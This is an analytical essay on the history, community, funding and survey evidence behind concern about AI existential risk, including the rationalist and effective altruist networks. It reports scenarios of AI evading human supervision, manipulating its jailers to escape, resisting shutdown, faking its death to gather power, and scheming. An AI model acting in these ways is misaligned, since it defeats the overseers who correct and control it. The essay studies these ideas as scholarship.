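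After a few such vetoes, the box tries less direct routes. It finds that births fall where people take a certain drug against tooth decay, and recommends the drug. The board tests the drug on animals and finds no effect on fertility. In people, the drug causes a mutation that reduces fertility when combined with another mutation, which is caused by a popular baldness remedy that animals don't take. The box has concealed nothing, because it has no information about genes and has only found a correlation. Lem insisted that the box was no "electronic Satan". He thought it might even lower the general level of intelligence over a century, because clever people are harder to regulate.

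Lem's machine goes further than Wiener's examples by getting around human supervision without meaning to deceive anyone. It does not improve itself or threaten extinction, and Lem drew the political conclusion that people should use such machines for research and keep the decisions for themselves. His worry did not come from longtermism. In *Existential Technologies*, Konior contrasts him with William MacAskill, because Lem doubted that people could foresee the distant results of their actions or that today's morality would last.

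An earlier Soviet story, Anatoly Dneprov's *Crabs on the Island*, first published in 1958, contains another part of the argument. Dneprov was a physicist at an institute of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, according to Larque Press' *International Science Fiction No. 2* (2018). In the story, a military engineer lands on an island with a mechanical crab that builds copies of itself from metal. He wants the copies to compete and evolve into a weapon, but they evolve in ways he did not plan, and one eventually kills him for the metal in his teeth.

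The crab has no grudge against the engineer, who simply contains material it can use. This is closer than Čapek's rebellion to the modern account of extinction as a side effect. But the crabs are not intelligent, and their behaviour comes from natural selection, whereas a superintelligence would arrive at it by reasoning.

There is much less evidence from China. In the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic more than two thousand years old, a gardener refuses to use a water-raising device because people who rely on machines acquire "machine hearts". He fears for the character of people who use machines and does not imagine machines taking over. Muehlhauser's timeline, which stops in 1993, contains no Chinese or Japanese work. That gap may reflect what English-speaking historians can read, since Čapek's play is the only entry that did not first appear in English, and Lem is missing too. But no early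 Chinese or Japanese counterpart to Good's essay is known, and a claim that the full argument arose worldwide would need one.

### What the Extropians, Yudkowsky and Bostrom added

For two decades after Good's proposal, nobody made the danger a field of study. In 1993 the American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that people could not keep a superintelligence locked up. He reasoned that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would have years to devise "helpful advice" that would also set the prisoner free.

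The Extropians, a group centred in California, hoped technology would overcome ageing and death. Their mailing list began in 1991 and had members in several countries. According to Muehlhauser, many of the ideas that Bostrom and Yudkowsky later published came up there first. Most Extropians looked forward to superintelligence, as did Yudkowsky. He helped found his institute in Atlanta in 2000 to build it as soon as possible, then decided that it would not be benevolent unless someone worked out how to make it so. The institute moved to the Bay Area in 2005. Bostrom, who is Swedish, published *Existential Risks* while teaching at Yale and spent most of his later career at Oxford.

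Their largest intellectual contribution was to make the argument general. Good had described a machine that schemes to stay switched on, but he did not show that machines with different goals would do the same. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in 2008 that they would, and in 2012 Bostrom developed this argument into the thesis of instrumental convergence. Bostrom also argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. This is a reply to people who expect a clever enough machine to be kind, as Butler did when he imagined machines without jealousy, avarice or evil passions.

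Yudkowsky stressed that human values are too complicated to write down as a short instruction. Novelists had already anticipated some of the concerns about AI risk. In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), robots ordered to guard people from harm interfere in every part of life and lobotomise those who resist. Thomas Ryan's *The Adolescence of P1* (1977) features a program that fakes its own death to gather power in secret, much like the deceptive AI in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

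The concept of existential risk was also new. It put AI in the same category as nuclear war and engineered disease, and gave people a reason to compare these dangers by how much of the future each could destroy. Organisations, paid researchers and eventually large donors came with it. When a reader of Muehlhauser's timeline doubted that the history was worth the effort, Muehlhauser replied that there had been a remote chance of finding a good idea that was new to him, and that he hadn't found one. By 2012 the community had either absorbed the earlier literature or rediscovered what was in it.

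Critics tell much the same history, and neither Grba (2025) nor Wang places the idea's origin in the Bay Area. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba traces it from the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann through Good and Vinge to Bostrom, and regards much of it as science fiction and religious longing presented as scholarship. Grba's substantive objection is that Bostrom explains how a superintelligent program might take over the world but not how it would become superintelligent. Wang traces the concern to cybernetics and to transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology, which includes the Extropians.

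### Galton's problem

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in more than 300 societies. Francis Galton asked how many of the cases were independent. If ten peoples copied a custom from the same neighbour, they count as one case. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem.

Early warnings about AI are much stronger evidence of the risk if the writers reached their views independently. Suppose each of five writers would be twice as likely to worry if the risk were real as if it were not. If all five reached their views independently, their likelihood ratios multiply to 32, which raises a starting probability of 10 per cent to 78 per cent. If four only repeated the first, the ratio stays at 2 and the probability rises only to 18 per cent.

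The timeline contains a clear case of repetition. In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz, an engineer in Canada, wrote that human survival might depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, or that the machine might make humanity redundant. These are Good's ideas in almost Good's words, so the passage is not evidence that the idea arose independently in Canada.

| Author | Known contact with earlier work | What the author added |
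|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1951 | Names *Erewhon*, the 1872 novel in which Butler expanded his letter | Digital computers as the machines that will take control |
| Dneprov, 1958 | None documented, but *Scientific American* had described von Neumann's ideas about self-copying machines in 1955 | Death as a side effect of gathering material |
| Wiener, 1960 | Names Butler and several folk tales | Badly chosen goals in machines too fast to interrupt |
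| Lem, 1964 | Names Wiener | A learning system that gets around its supervisors |
| Good, 1965 | Worked with Turing and knew the idea from science fiction | Machines that design better machines |

It would be a mistake to count these five authors as having discovered the idea independently. Only Dneprov has no documented link to the others, and he could easily have had one. A Russian translation of Wiener's *Cybernetics* came out in the same year as his story. Fiction also spread between countries, with *R.U.R.* reaching New York in 1922, London in 1923 and Tokyo in 1924.

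They were not copying either. Lem could take from Wiener the general warning that automatic regulators have unpredictable effects, but he had to work out how a regulator would get past a human veto. Adding a step to an argument requires thinking about the problem, while someone can repeat a conclusion without understanding it, so the additions are better evidence of independent judgment than the shared conclusion is.

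A common source also weakens the evidence less when that source is the technology itself. Good and Lem both wrote about the perceptron, an early artificial neural network that learned from examples, and both thought machines of that kind might lead to much greater intelligence. If two neighbours complain about a noise they both heard, each complaint is evidence of the noise, but a complaint from someone who only heard about it from a neighbour adds little. It is often impossible to tell how much of the early AI writers' thinking came from the machines and how much from other writers.

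Similar political circumstances can also produce similar ideas. In 1966 the novelist Dennis Feltham Jones and the non-fiction writer C. M. Cade both described governments racing to build superintelligent computers and losing control to them. Cade reasoned that a state which withheld information from its machine would get worse decisions, so competition would push states to give their machines everything they knew. The Cold War, which had nothing to do with Silicon Valley, is enough to explain why both writers had this idea in the same year.

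The list of early writers is also selective, because historians who search for forerunners of a worry will find people who worried. Good thought it curious that people so seldom discussed the intelligence explosion outside science fiction. He mentioned B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. If most specialists of the time ignored or dismissed the danger, the few who worried do not show that knowledge of computers generally led people to fear them.

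### Cross-cultural stories and the claim about Japan

*Imagining AI* (Cave and Dihal, 2023) collects studies of how different cultures imagine intelligent machines, with chapters on Japan, South Korea, China, and the Middle East and North Africa. It came out of a project that the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge ran from 2018 to 2022, partly funded by DeepMind. The book documents many ways of imagining AI besides robot servants and robot killers. But its publisher writes in a summary that Hollywood narratives dominate perceptions of AI in the English-speaking West "and beyond". This is Galton's problem on a global scale, because people in Lagos and Seoul who say that machines might take over may be drawing on a local tradition or may have got the idea from films like *The Terminator*.

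Japan is the usual example of a culture that doesn't fear AI. In the common account, Westerners grow up with Frankenstein, while the Japanese grow up with the Shinto belief that objects can have spirits and with Astro Boy, the friendly robot hero Osamu Tezuka created in the early 1950s. If this were right, fear of AI would seem peculiar to the West.

The strong form of the claim is false. In the *Tsukumogami ki*, a Japanese tale from before 1600, discarded household tools come to life, take revenge on humans and eat them, until Buddhist powers subdue the tools. Belief in the spirits of objects can evidently produce fear as well as affection. In a late-1960s volume of Tezuka's own manga series *Phoenix*, supercomputers rule the world's last cities, and a quarrel between two of the computers leads to a nuclear war that destroys humanity.

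Surveys of attitudes do not fit the stereotype well either. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues gave a questionnaire about negative attitudes to robots to 467 people in seven countries. They reported in 2007 that the Americans were the most positive and the Japanese were less positive than people generally assume. About half the participants came from online communities about Sony's robot dog, so the results are weak evidence about whole populations. The questions were also about robots in daily life rather than extinction.

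The weaker claim that friendly robots are more prominent in Japanese popular culture than in American may well be true, but it has little bearing on whether AI is dangerous. The discarded tools want revenge and Astro Boy wants to help, while the modern argument concerns a machine that is indifferent to people. Someone could grow up with either story and still find Wiener's bottle factory example convincing.

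### Which parts of the charge survive

Good had described an intelligence explosion, possible extermination and a machine that prevents its own shutdown before Yudkowsky was born, so it is wrong to say that the idea began in the Bay Area and spread from there to everyone else. But most people who worry today probably learned the argument in the form that Bostrom and Yudkowsky gave it, rather than from Good or from Lem, whose *Summa* had no English translation until 2013. These later readers agree because the argument spread to them, not because they each reached it independently.

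This history doesn't show whether the membership claim is true. Chess came from India, but for much of the twentieth century most of the best players were Soviet. Similarly, concern about AI existential risk has roots in Christchurch, Kraków and Oxford, but it could now depend on people and money from one Californian network.

The early dates are mixed evidence on whether people believe in the risk because it is real. Butler wanted to destroy all machines when the most impressive ones ran on steam, so people can give such warnings even when no machine is dangerous. The folk tales that Wiener cited, such as the one about the sorcerer's apprentice who cannot stop his enchanted broom, suggest that people have long found it natural to imagine servants escaping control. People might have imagined the same about computers even if computers were harmless.

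Wiener and Lem went beyond retelling such stories by predicting that learning systems would meet their assigned goals in ways nobody wanted, and that supervisors would have trouble noticing. Researchers have since observed this, for example when human feedback made AI systems more convincing but not more often right. Two writers who were only passing on an old myth probably wouldn't have gotten the mechanism right, so their success supports the argument about misaligned goals. The further step to extinction relies much more on Good's intelligence explosion, for which nobody had experimental evidence in 1965.

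## Measuring the influence of the rationalist and effective altruist communities

The membership claim is hard to test because the community has no clear boundary. Some people call themselves effective altruists or rationalists, while others take the movement's money, or live and work among its members, without using either name. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety community, has met people in EA-branded clothes who told her that they didn't agree with all the ideas but liked the community. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some members also advise one another on web forums not to mention a project's links with EA.

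A survey that asks people which movement they belong to would miss many rationalists and effective altruists. Counting everyone with an EA grant would overcount them, because some recipients were computer science professors who wanted a semester free from teaching and never looked into where the money came from.

### How the community produces knowledge

In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Ahmed and four colleagues argue that effective altruists, longtermists and students of existential risk have merged into a single "epistemic community", meaning one with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applies an older definition to AI researchers in general: a network of professionals whose recognised expertise gives them authority on policy. Climate scientists would qualify under either definition, so belonging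 to an epistemic community is not a defect in itself, though it becomes one if the community's methods keep members from finding out that they are wrong.

Ahmed's group began in 2022 by looking at who received money from the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. They then analysed four places where the community recruits people and develops its ideas.

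A typical member starts with web forums and career advice. The career site 80,000 Hours recommends problems that are important, tractable and neglected, and for years it presented AI safety as badly neglected. Its job board directs readers to AI companies and, more recently, to the British government. In *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed says that recruits came mostly from computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics and physics, with some from philosophy, and that they read the same few books by Bostrom, Ord and MacAskill. On the forums, they post research that no journal has reviewed, and others quickly build on it.

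The second site is forecasting, which produces dates for the arrival of advanced AI and probabilities of disaster. These estimates have spread well beyond the community's own forums. According to Hendrix, Senator Chuck Schumer went round the room at one of the US Senate's forums on AI asking people for their "p(doom)", the community's slang for the probability of catastrophe.

Research papers turn the moral concern into technical problems that engineers can work on. Ahmed complains that the community defines these problems so loosely that measurable improvements in safety are hard to identify.

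The prize competitions are the best evidence of how the community handles disagreement. In 2022 the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for writing that changed its mind about AI. It put the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control at 15 per cent if people build human-level AI by 2070, and offered the same top prize for moving that figure below 3 per cent or above 75 per cent. But the fund's staff were to judge most entries by whether the entries changed their own views, and the earlier works they named as models all came from inside the community. After FTX went bankrupt, Beckstead wrote in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* that the fund would probably never pay, and advised contestants to enter a similar contest at Open Philanthropy.

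The study is good evidence that this community exists and reproduces itself. It cannot show what share of people worried about AI existential risk belong to it. Ahmed and her colleagues started from one EA donor's grants, which would lead them to effective altruists, and chose not to examine other communities in depth.

The study appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a 2024 issue of First Monday whose contributors reviewed one another's papers. Jacob Metcalf, one of the issue's editors, told Hendrix that they wanted a "supportive" review process because earlier reviewers had found several of the papers too negative about AI researchers. Critics complain that people in AI safety work in much the same way, as a small, like-minded group checking one another's work. The review process is a reason to read the paper's general claims with some care, but not to doubt its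 descriptions of websites and prizes that anyone can look up.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, draws on Ahmed's study to warn about intellectual monoculture and heavy reliance on trust and reputation. The 17 specialists interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) disagreed more than outsiders might expect, which is some evidence against a monoculture.

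### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make a larger claim about the same people. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism (the belief that superhuman AI will soon transform history), cosmism (the hope of spreading new kinds of minds through space), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these ideologies share an ancestry and many leading members, and that together they explain why companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. They also object to the concept of general intelligence, which is a separate question from who believes in it.

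They trace the ancestry to eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who has children. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, concludes that the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. One piece of evidence is a scoring system that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested. According to Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, it deducted points for an average IQ and scored people working on AI highest and people working on poverty or climate change low.

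The overlap among leaders is easy to document. In a digest of the paper's lists of people and organisations, Globaia places Bostrom under transhumanism, Extropianism, effective altruism and longtermism, and Yudkowsky under Extropianism, singularitarianism and rationalism. But the affiliations of two men are weak evidence about the thousands of people who joined one of these movements later. Effective altruism also has a second origin, in Oxford philosophers' arguments about giving to the poor, which doesn't trace back to Huxley.

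Torres, who spent ten years in the movement, told Hendrix that without these ideologies we would almost certainly not be talking about AGI. That seems too strong, because Turing and Good expected machines to match and surpass people decades before most of the seven ideologies existed, and the founders of AI research in the 1950s hoped to reproduce every feature of human intelligence. The claim is more plausible for particular companies.

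In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan, who writes from within effective altruism, replies that the label groups together people who disagree about nearly everything that matters. Brennan contrasts Yudkowsky, who wants an indefinite halt to AI research, with the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that anyone who delays AI is responsible for the deaths of sick children. Gebru and Torres count both as TESCREALists. Brennan concedes that the two men share assumptions that look odd from outside, such as that human minds are not special and that intelligences descended from us should spread across the stars, just as Republicans and Democrats would seem to have much in common to a medieval peasant. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all, when many effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism.

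Brennan's example seriously weakens the membership claim. If the bundle includes both the people most afraid of AI and the people most contemptuous of that fear, then belonging to it can't explain why anyone is afraid. Membership might still explain why both sides think AI is the most important technology in history, a belief that the fear also requires. So the thesis better explains why a certain group of people in California talk about superintelligence than which of them expect it to kill us.

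### Who the members are and where they live

Effective altruists are less concentrated in Silicon Valley than the claim of a parochial worldview suggests. Of the 2,078 people who answered the movement's 2024 survey, 34.4 per cent lived in the United States, 13.5 per cent in Britain and 32 per cent elsewhere in Europe. The Bay Area was home to 5.7 per cent, slightly fewer than London, and most respondents lived outside the big hubs. Respondents in Britain and the rest of Europe gave AI risk a higher priority than those in the United States did.

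The survey offers much stronger evidence for a different criticism, that the community is narrow in class and education. Nearly 80 per cent of those who named a university had attended one of the world's top 200, and about 30 per cent had attended one of the top 25. Seventy per cent of respondents leaned left and 4.5 per cent leaned right. About 7 per cent came from low- and middle-income countries, where most people live.

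Rationalists are more American than effective altruists. In LessWrong's *2022 Survey Results*, 51.1 per cent of respondents lived in the United States and 82.7 per cent were white, but fewer than 200 people answered. In a later survey with about 550 responses, 49.6 per cent lived in the United States, followed by 7.1 per cent in Canada and 6.7 per cent in Germany.

All these people chose to take part, and nobody has a full list of members to compare them with. The EA survey's organisers suspect that less committed people are underrepresented. A head count also gives a student in Warsaw the same weight as someone in San Francisco who decides where millions of dollars go, so the Bay Area's influence could be far greater than its 5.7 per cent share.

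### Who pays for the work

The membership claim is strongest on funding. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Coefficient has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on the transition to advanced AI. Transformer has an interest in the matter but little reason to be hostile, because Coefficient is also its main funder.

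Estimates of total funding for AI safety research are rough. *Closing the Gap*, a post by the blogger bradleclerc, puts outside funding in 2024 at $110 million to $130 million and says Open Philanthropy provided about 60 per cent of it. The post also puts Open Philanthropy's contribution at $50 million to $63 million, which would be between 38 and 57 per cent. On either figure, one donor provided roughly half of the outside funding. The next largest source was the Survival and Flourishing Fund of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, with about $152 million since 2019. Open Philanthropy's spending was on course to more than double in 2025, so funding was probably becoming more concentrated.

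The Future Fund was briefly a third source of funding on this scale. By mid-2022 it had reported about $132 million in grants and investments, some of it for other causes such as preventing pandemics, but it shut down a few months later. Ahmed had wondered what would be left of the community after a year. The community grew, which suggests that it didn't depend on any one donor, although it still had two others with much the same outlook.

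These totals exclude spending by governments and by AI companies on their own safety teams. Britain alone committed £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. The claim that effective altruists pay for AI safety is true of the independent non-profits and training programmes, but it is probably false of AI safety as a whole, and it has become less true as companies and governments have spent more.

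Concentrated funding does not show that the danger is imaginary, though some critics infer that it does. Malaria is real, and the Gates Foundation funds a large share of the world's research on it. A few rich donors would dominate the field whether they had noticed a real danger before governments did or had talked one another into believing in an imaginary one, so their dominance is almost no evidence either way.

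If the funding rewards one answer, we should give less weight to the opinions of the people it supports. A philosopher once asked Ahmed whether the community discloses its funding as researchers must when a tobacco company pays them. Tobacco companies paid for doubt because their profits depended on it, but it isn't obvious which opinion about extinction would benefit Moskovitz and Tallinn, who have both invested in Anthropic. The pressure on researchers is more likely to be social. After Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised the methods of existential risk research in a 2021 paper, Cremer wrote that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it, partly because colleagues disagreed about whether EA funders would stop supporting them and their institutions. If researchers expect to lose grants for expressing doubt, concern among a hundred grant-holders is not much stronger evidence than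 concern from one donor.

### Ties to AI companies and governments

The same circle helped start the companies it now warns about. Torres told Hendrix that Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg had long been involved in these movements before co-founding DeepMind, and that Yudkowsky was instrumental in getting the company its first funding. OpenAI's Sam Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting him and many others interested in AGI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* similarly traces OpenAI's founding to the "doomer" canon. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and received a seat on its board, and Tallinn was an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic.

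The heads of these companies are therefore not independent sources when they say that AI could end humanity. But their agreement does not prove that all their employees belong to the rationalist or effective altruist communities. Torres acknowledges having friends at DeepMind who work on narrow problems and reject the whole outlook.

Paul Christiano's career shows how closely some of these organisations are linked. He worked at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, began as a project. When Transformer described the network, he was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and his wife was a senior adviser on AI at Coefficient. METR had hired people from Coefficient and from 80,000 Hours. A warning from METR, a grant from Coefficient and a concern at the federal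 centre could therefore all have come out of the same conversations. These links are not improper, and in a young field there may have been few other people to hire.

The effect of this access is harder to measure. Metcalf told Hendrix that EA and longtermist non-profits spend $10 million a year placing fellows in Congress. The Senate working group's AI plan, published in May 2024, nevertheless emphasized innovation. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, takes the plan's section on guarding against AI risks as a sign of the community's political relevance. A section in a non-binding plan is a modest return on that spending. Two years later, the White House was campaigning against the movement by name.

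### What the field lost outside the universities

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics dismissed AI existential risk as "very fringe". Another academic, Naomi Saphra, compared their suspicion to what people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion. Researchers worried about the risk built their own institutions instead, with their own donors, training programmes and places to publish.

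Publishing without peer review let these communities share their work faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, says that even a fast conference takes three months to publish a paper, which he likens to three years elsewhere. People who expect superintelligence within a few years have a reason not to wait. Peer review in computer science is also a poor model at the moment, because overworked reviewers are handing papers to ChatGPT.

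AI safety researchers who bypassed the usual publication venues lost readers who had no reason to hold back criticism. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside academia gave him for not publishing in those venues. One was that everybody they wanted to talk to already worked with them. The AI Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits people whom existing members trust, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough to qualify. Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers from AI safety rediscover methods that language processing already had.

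The more serious problem is with the evidence about the risk itself. Transformer quotes researchers who compared experiments on AI "scheming", in which a model pursues hidden aims, with the ape-language research of the 1970s. The people who taught chimpanzees sign language were eager for them to talk, and read sentences into what may have been imitation. The researchers warn that papers on scheming come mostly from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected AGI soon, and whose expectations may similarly lead them to see a rogue agent in ambiguous behaviour. These critics take the danger seriously and want better experiments. Results from people outside that set, and from experiments that could have found no scheming, therefore deserve extra weight.

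Inside the companies, the bias can run in the opposite direction. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that it was much easier to publish claims about how good AI will be than to publish discussion of its downsides. Another said that lawyers and communications staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that people avoided projects they didn't expect to get past them. The published research may overstate the danger where non-profits wrote it and understate it where companies did, and nobody knows the net effect.

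The community and its critics in AI ethics are both insular. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), an analysis of more than 6,000 papers, found that safety and ethics researchers mostly collaborate within their own fields, with few connections between the two. The study also describes effective altruism as a heavy influence on the safety side.

### Safety groups in Africa, Latin America and Asia

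Defenders often answer the charge of parochialism by pointing to AI safety groups in Nairobi, São Paulo or Tokyo. Whether such a group adds independent support for the concern depends on how it came to its view. If a San Francisco foundation funds groups in ten countries and picks people who already share its concern, Galton's problem applies, because the groups' views have a common source. However good their work, the ten groups then count as a single opinion on whether AI threatens humanity.

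To judge a group's independence, it helps to know where its founders learned the argument for AI existential risk and what would happen to the group if it concluded that the risk was small. A group that would lose its only grant is in a weak position to report that conclusion. Work on topics its funders hadn't considered would be a sign of independent thought, as Lem's additions to Wiener's ideas were.

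Condor Camp in Brazil is almost purely an offshoot of effective altruism. Members of the movement launched it in 2022 to introduce students at leading Brazilian universities to work on existential risk. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a Spanish-language group, also grew out of the movement, and when it ran short of money in 2023 it appealed for help on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its agenda owes less to the movement than its funding does. Besides AI regulation, it has studied how Argentina could feed itself, and perhaps other countries, if a nuclear war or huge volcanic eruption dimmed the sun. That question arises more naturally in a southern-hemisphere food exporter than in California.

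The ILINA Program in Nairobi trains African researchers in AI safety and governance. Its founder, the Kenyan legal scholar Cecil Abungu, has worked with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which Tallinn co-founded, so he did not come to the subject independently of these communities. But a lawyer in Kenya has less to gain socially from sharing their views than a programmer who lives in Berkeley.

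Abungu is also one of about two dozen co-authors of *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), led by Samuel Segun and Rachel Adams. Adams runs a research centre in South Africa that has relied on Canadian development aid rather than EA donors. The paper calls for an African AI safety institute, and the dangers it describes as distinctive to Africa include faked videos at election time, lost jobs, and dependence on foreign companies for data and computing power. This agenda is independent but mostly not about extinction, so the word "safety" in the title is not evidence that its authors share the concern about AI x-risk.

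Japan has the best claim to a partly separate tradition. Hiroshi Yamakawa helped found the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative in 2015, which aims to build human-like AI modeled on the brain. He later proposed a research field he calls post-singularity symbiosis. He assumes that superintelligence may arrive and escape human control, and studies how people could go on living alongside it. Most Western safety researchers work on preventing that situation, and many would call it hopeless. Yamakawa knows their work, so he didn't develop his ideas in isolation, but he has drawn his own conclusion from the premise that humans may lose control.

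The same questions about founders and money apply to Concordia AI in Beijing, though in China the government's view counts for more than any donor's. Training complicates all these cases. MATS and ARENA, two programmes that teach alignment research, depend on a small circle of EA-aligned donors. A researcher from Lagos or Manila who trains in one of them will probably return home with the community's reading list and contacts who can fund her. She may also have seen the experiments for herself, and her opinion of them deserves as much weight as anyone's.

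## Comparing AI researchers across countries

People who publish AI research are a good group for testing the charge of parochialism. They know the technology, they come from dozens of countries, and most have little to do with rationalists or effective altruists. If concern about existential risk depends on belonging to that subculture, most of these researchers should not share it.

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, so the surveyors belong to the community whose influence is in dispute. Open Philanthropy paid for the 2023 survey and helped pay for the first. The respondents are more independent of that community. In 2023 only 10.3 per cent said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, an option meant for people with a particular interest in the subject.

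### The surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023

In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues sent a survey to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and reported the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

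The later surveys added a more direct question about the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), each respondent got one of three versions at random. One was about future AI advances in general, another was about the next 100 years, and the third was about disasters that happen because people cannot control advanced AI.

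| Survey | Authors invited | Replies | Median for "extremely bad" | Median for extinction or similar disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Two conferences | 352 (21%) | 5% | Not asked |
| 2022 | Half the authors at the same two conferences | 738 (about 17%) | 5% | 5% in general, 10% from loss of control |
| 2023 | Five conferences and a journal | 2,778 (15%) | 5% | 5% in general, 5% within 100 years, 10% from loss of control |

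The median probability for disasters from loss of control was twice the median for all disasters that AI could cause, even though the first group is only part of the second and so cannot be more probable. Different people answered each version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a cause apparently made disaster seem more likely. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate 2019 survey in which the median for "extremely bad" outcomes was only 2 per cent. The 5 per cent figure is therefore a rough indication that researchers do not dismiss the danger, but a poor estimate of its size.

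Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* cites headlines from January 2024 saying that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. The survey question also covered permanent disempowerment, and Grace's 2025 *FAQ* for AI Impacts says that many respondents may have had something other than extinction in mind. The question's wording still fits the definition of existential risk.

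The typical respondent in 2023 was much less alarmed than Yudkowsky, and a researcher can give catastrophe a 5 per cent probability without thinking that it deserves priority now. About 70 per cent of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, and 54 per cent called the alignment problem very important or one of the most important in the field. But they did not generally think that working on it today was more valuable than other work in AI. More than half also thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research.

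Still, about a thousand published AI researchers, 38 per cent of the 2,704 who answered the question about outcomes, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad one. Even if everyone who had thought "a great deal" about the subject belonged to the subculture and gave a high figure, they would account for fewer than 300 of that thousand, leaving over 700. This is good evidence against the strongest form of the membership claim, and it doesn't depend on what the researchers who ignored the survey believe.

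### Researchers educated in Asia

In the 2016 survey, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America. The figures for China and the United States were 28 and 76 years. Differences in seniority, citations, gender and question wording did not explain the gap. The 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) reports that the gap appeared in all three surveys. It seems to have narrowed, since in 2023 respondents educated in Asia expected such machines 11 years earlier than all other respondents.

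In 2016, the Asian and North American groups both expected AI to be able to drive trucks in a little over ten years. For the automation of every human job, the Asian estimate was 104 years and the North American one was 169. Region may affect forecasts most where people have the least evidence, as one would expect if they fill the gaps with local assumptions. However, the survey asked about too few jobs to establish this pattern.

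Researchers who expect powerful AI soon do not necessarily fear it. The paper on the 2023 survey breaks down answers about AI's outcomes by region, which the paper on the 2016 survey does not. The median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 10 per cent among respondents educated in Asia and 5 per cent among those educated in North America or Europe. On the question with five outcomes, the median for "extremely bad" was 5 per cent in every region. The Asian group gave a higher probability than the North American group to an extremely good outcome (15 per cent against 10) and a lower one to a moderately bad outcome (10 per cent against 15).

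Researchers educated closest to California were not the most worried about AI, although one would expect them to be if the worry had spread from there. The regional medians don't show that researchers from Asia worry twice as much, however. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, and in the whole sample between 41 and 51 per cent gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, depending on the wording. When that share is so close to half, a shift of a few percentage points can move a group's median from 5 to 10 per cent. The loss-of-control wording had an effect of the same size. Grace and colleagues give the regional medians without margins of error, so the safer conclusion is that no large region was much less worried than the others.

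"Asia" also combines China, India, Japan and South Korea, which may differ more from one another than the Asian average differs from the North American one. In 2016, too few people educated in Africa or South America replied for the researchers to report those regions separately.

### How sampling can hide or create a regional difference

The surveys classify people by where they earned their first degree, not by where they live. Someone who earned that degree in Beijing and then worked in San Francisco for ten years counts as Asian. Grace and colleagues noted in their paper on the 2016 survey that many of their Asian respondents studied or worked outside Asia. Some of the concern in the Asian group could therefore have come from colleagues in California. If respondents who stayed in Asia were as worried as those who left, migration would not explain the result.

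Surveying authors from these conferences probably makes countries look more alike than they are. The venues publish in English, and their authors read many of the same papers and hear the same talks. An engineer who publishes only in Chinese or Russian, or who builds systems for a ministry and publishes nothing, is never invited to take part. So when authors in Seoul and Toronto agree, their views are not fully independent. Galton raised the same problem about neighbouring peoples, who may share customs because one borrowed them from the other. The problem is smaller if the authors share experience of the same AI systems rather than the same essays about extinction.

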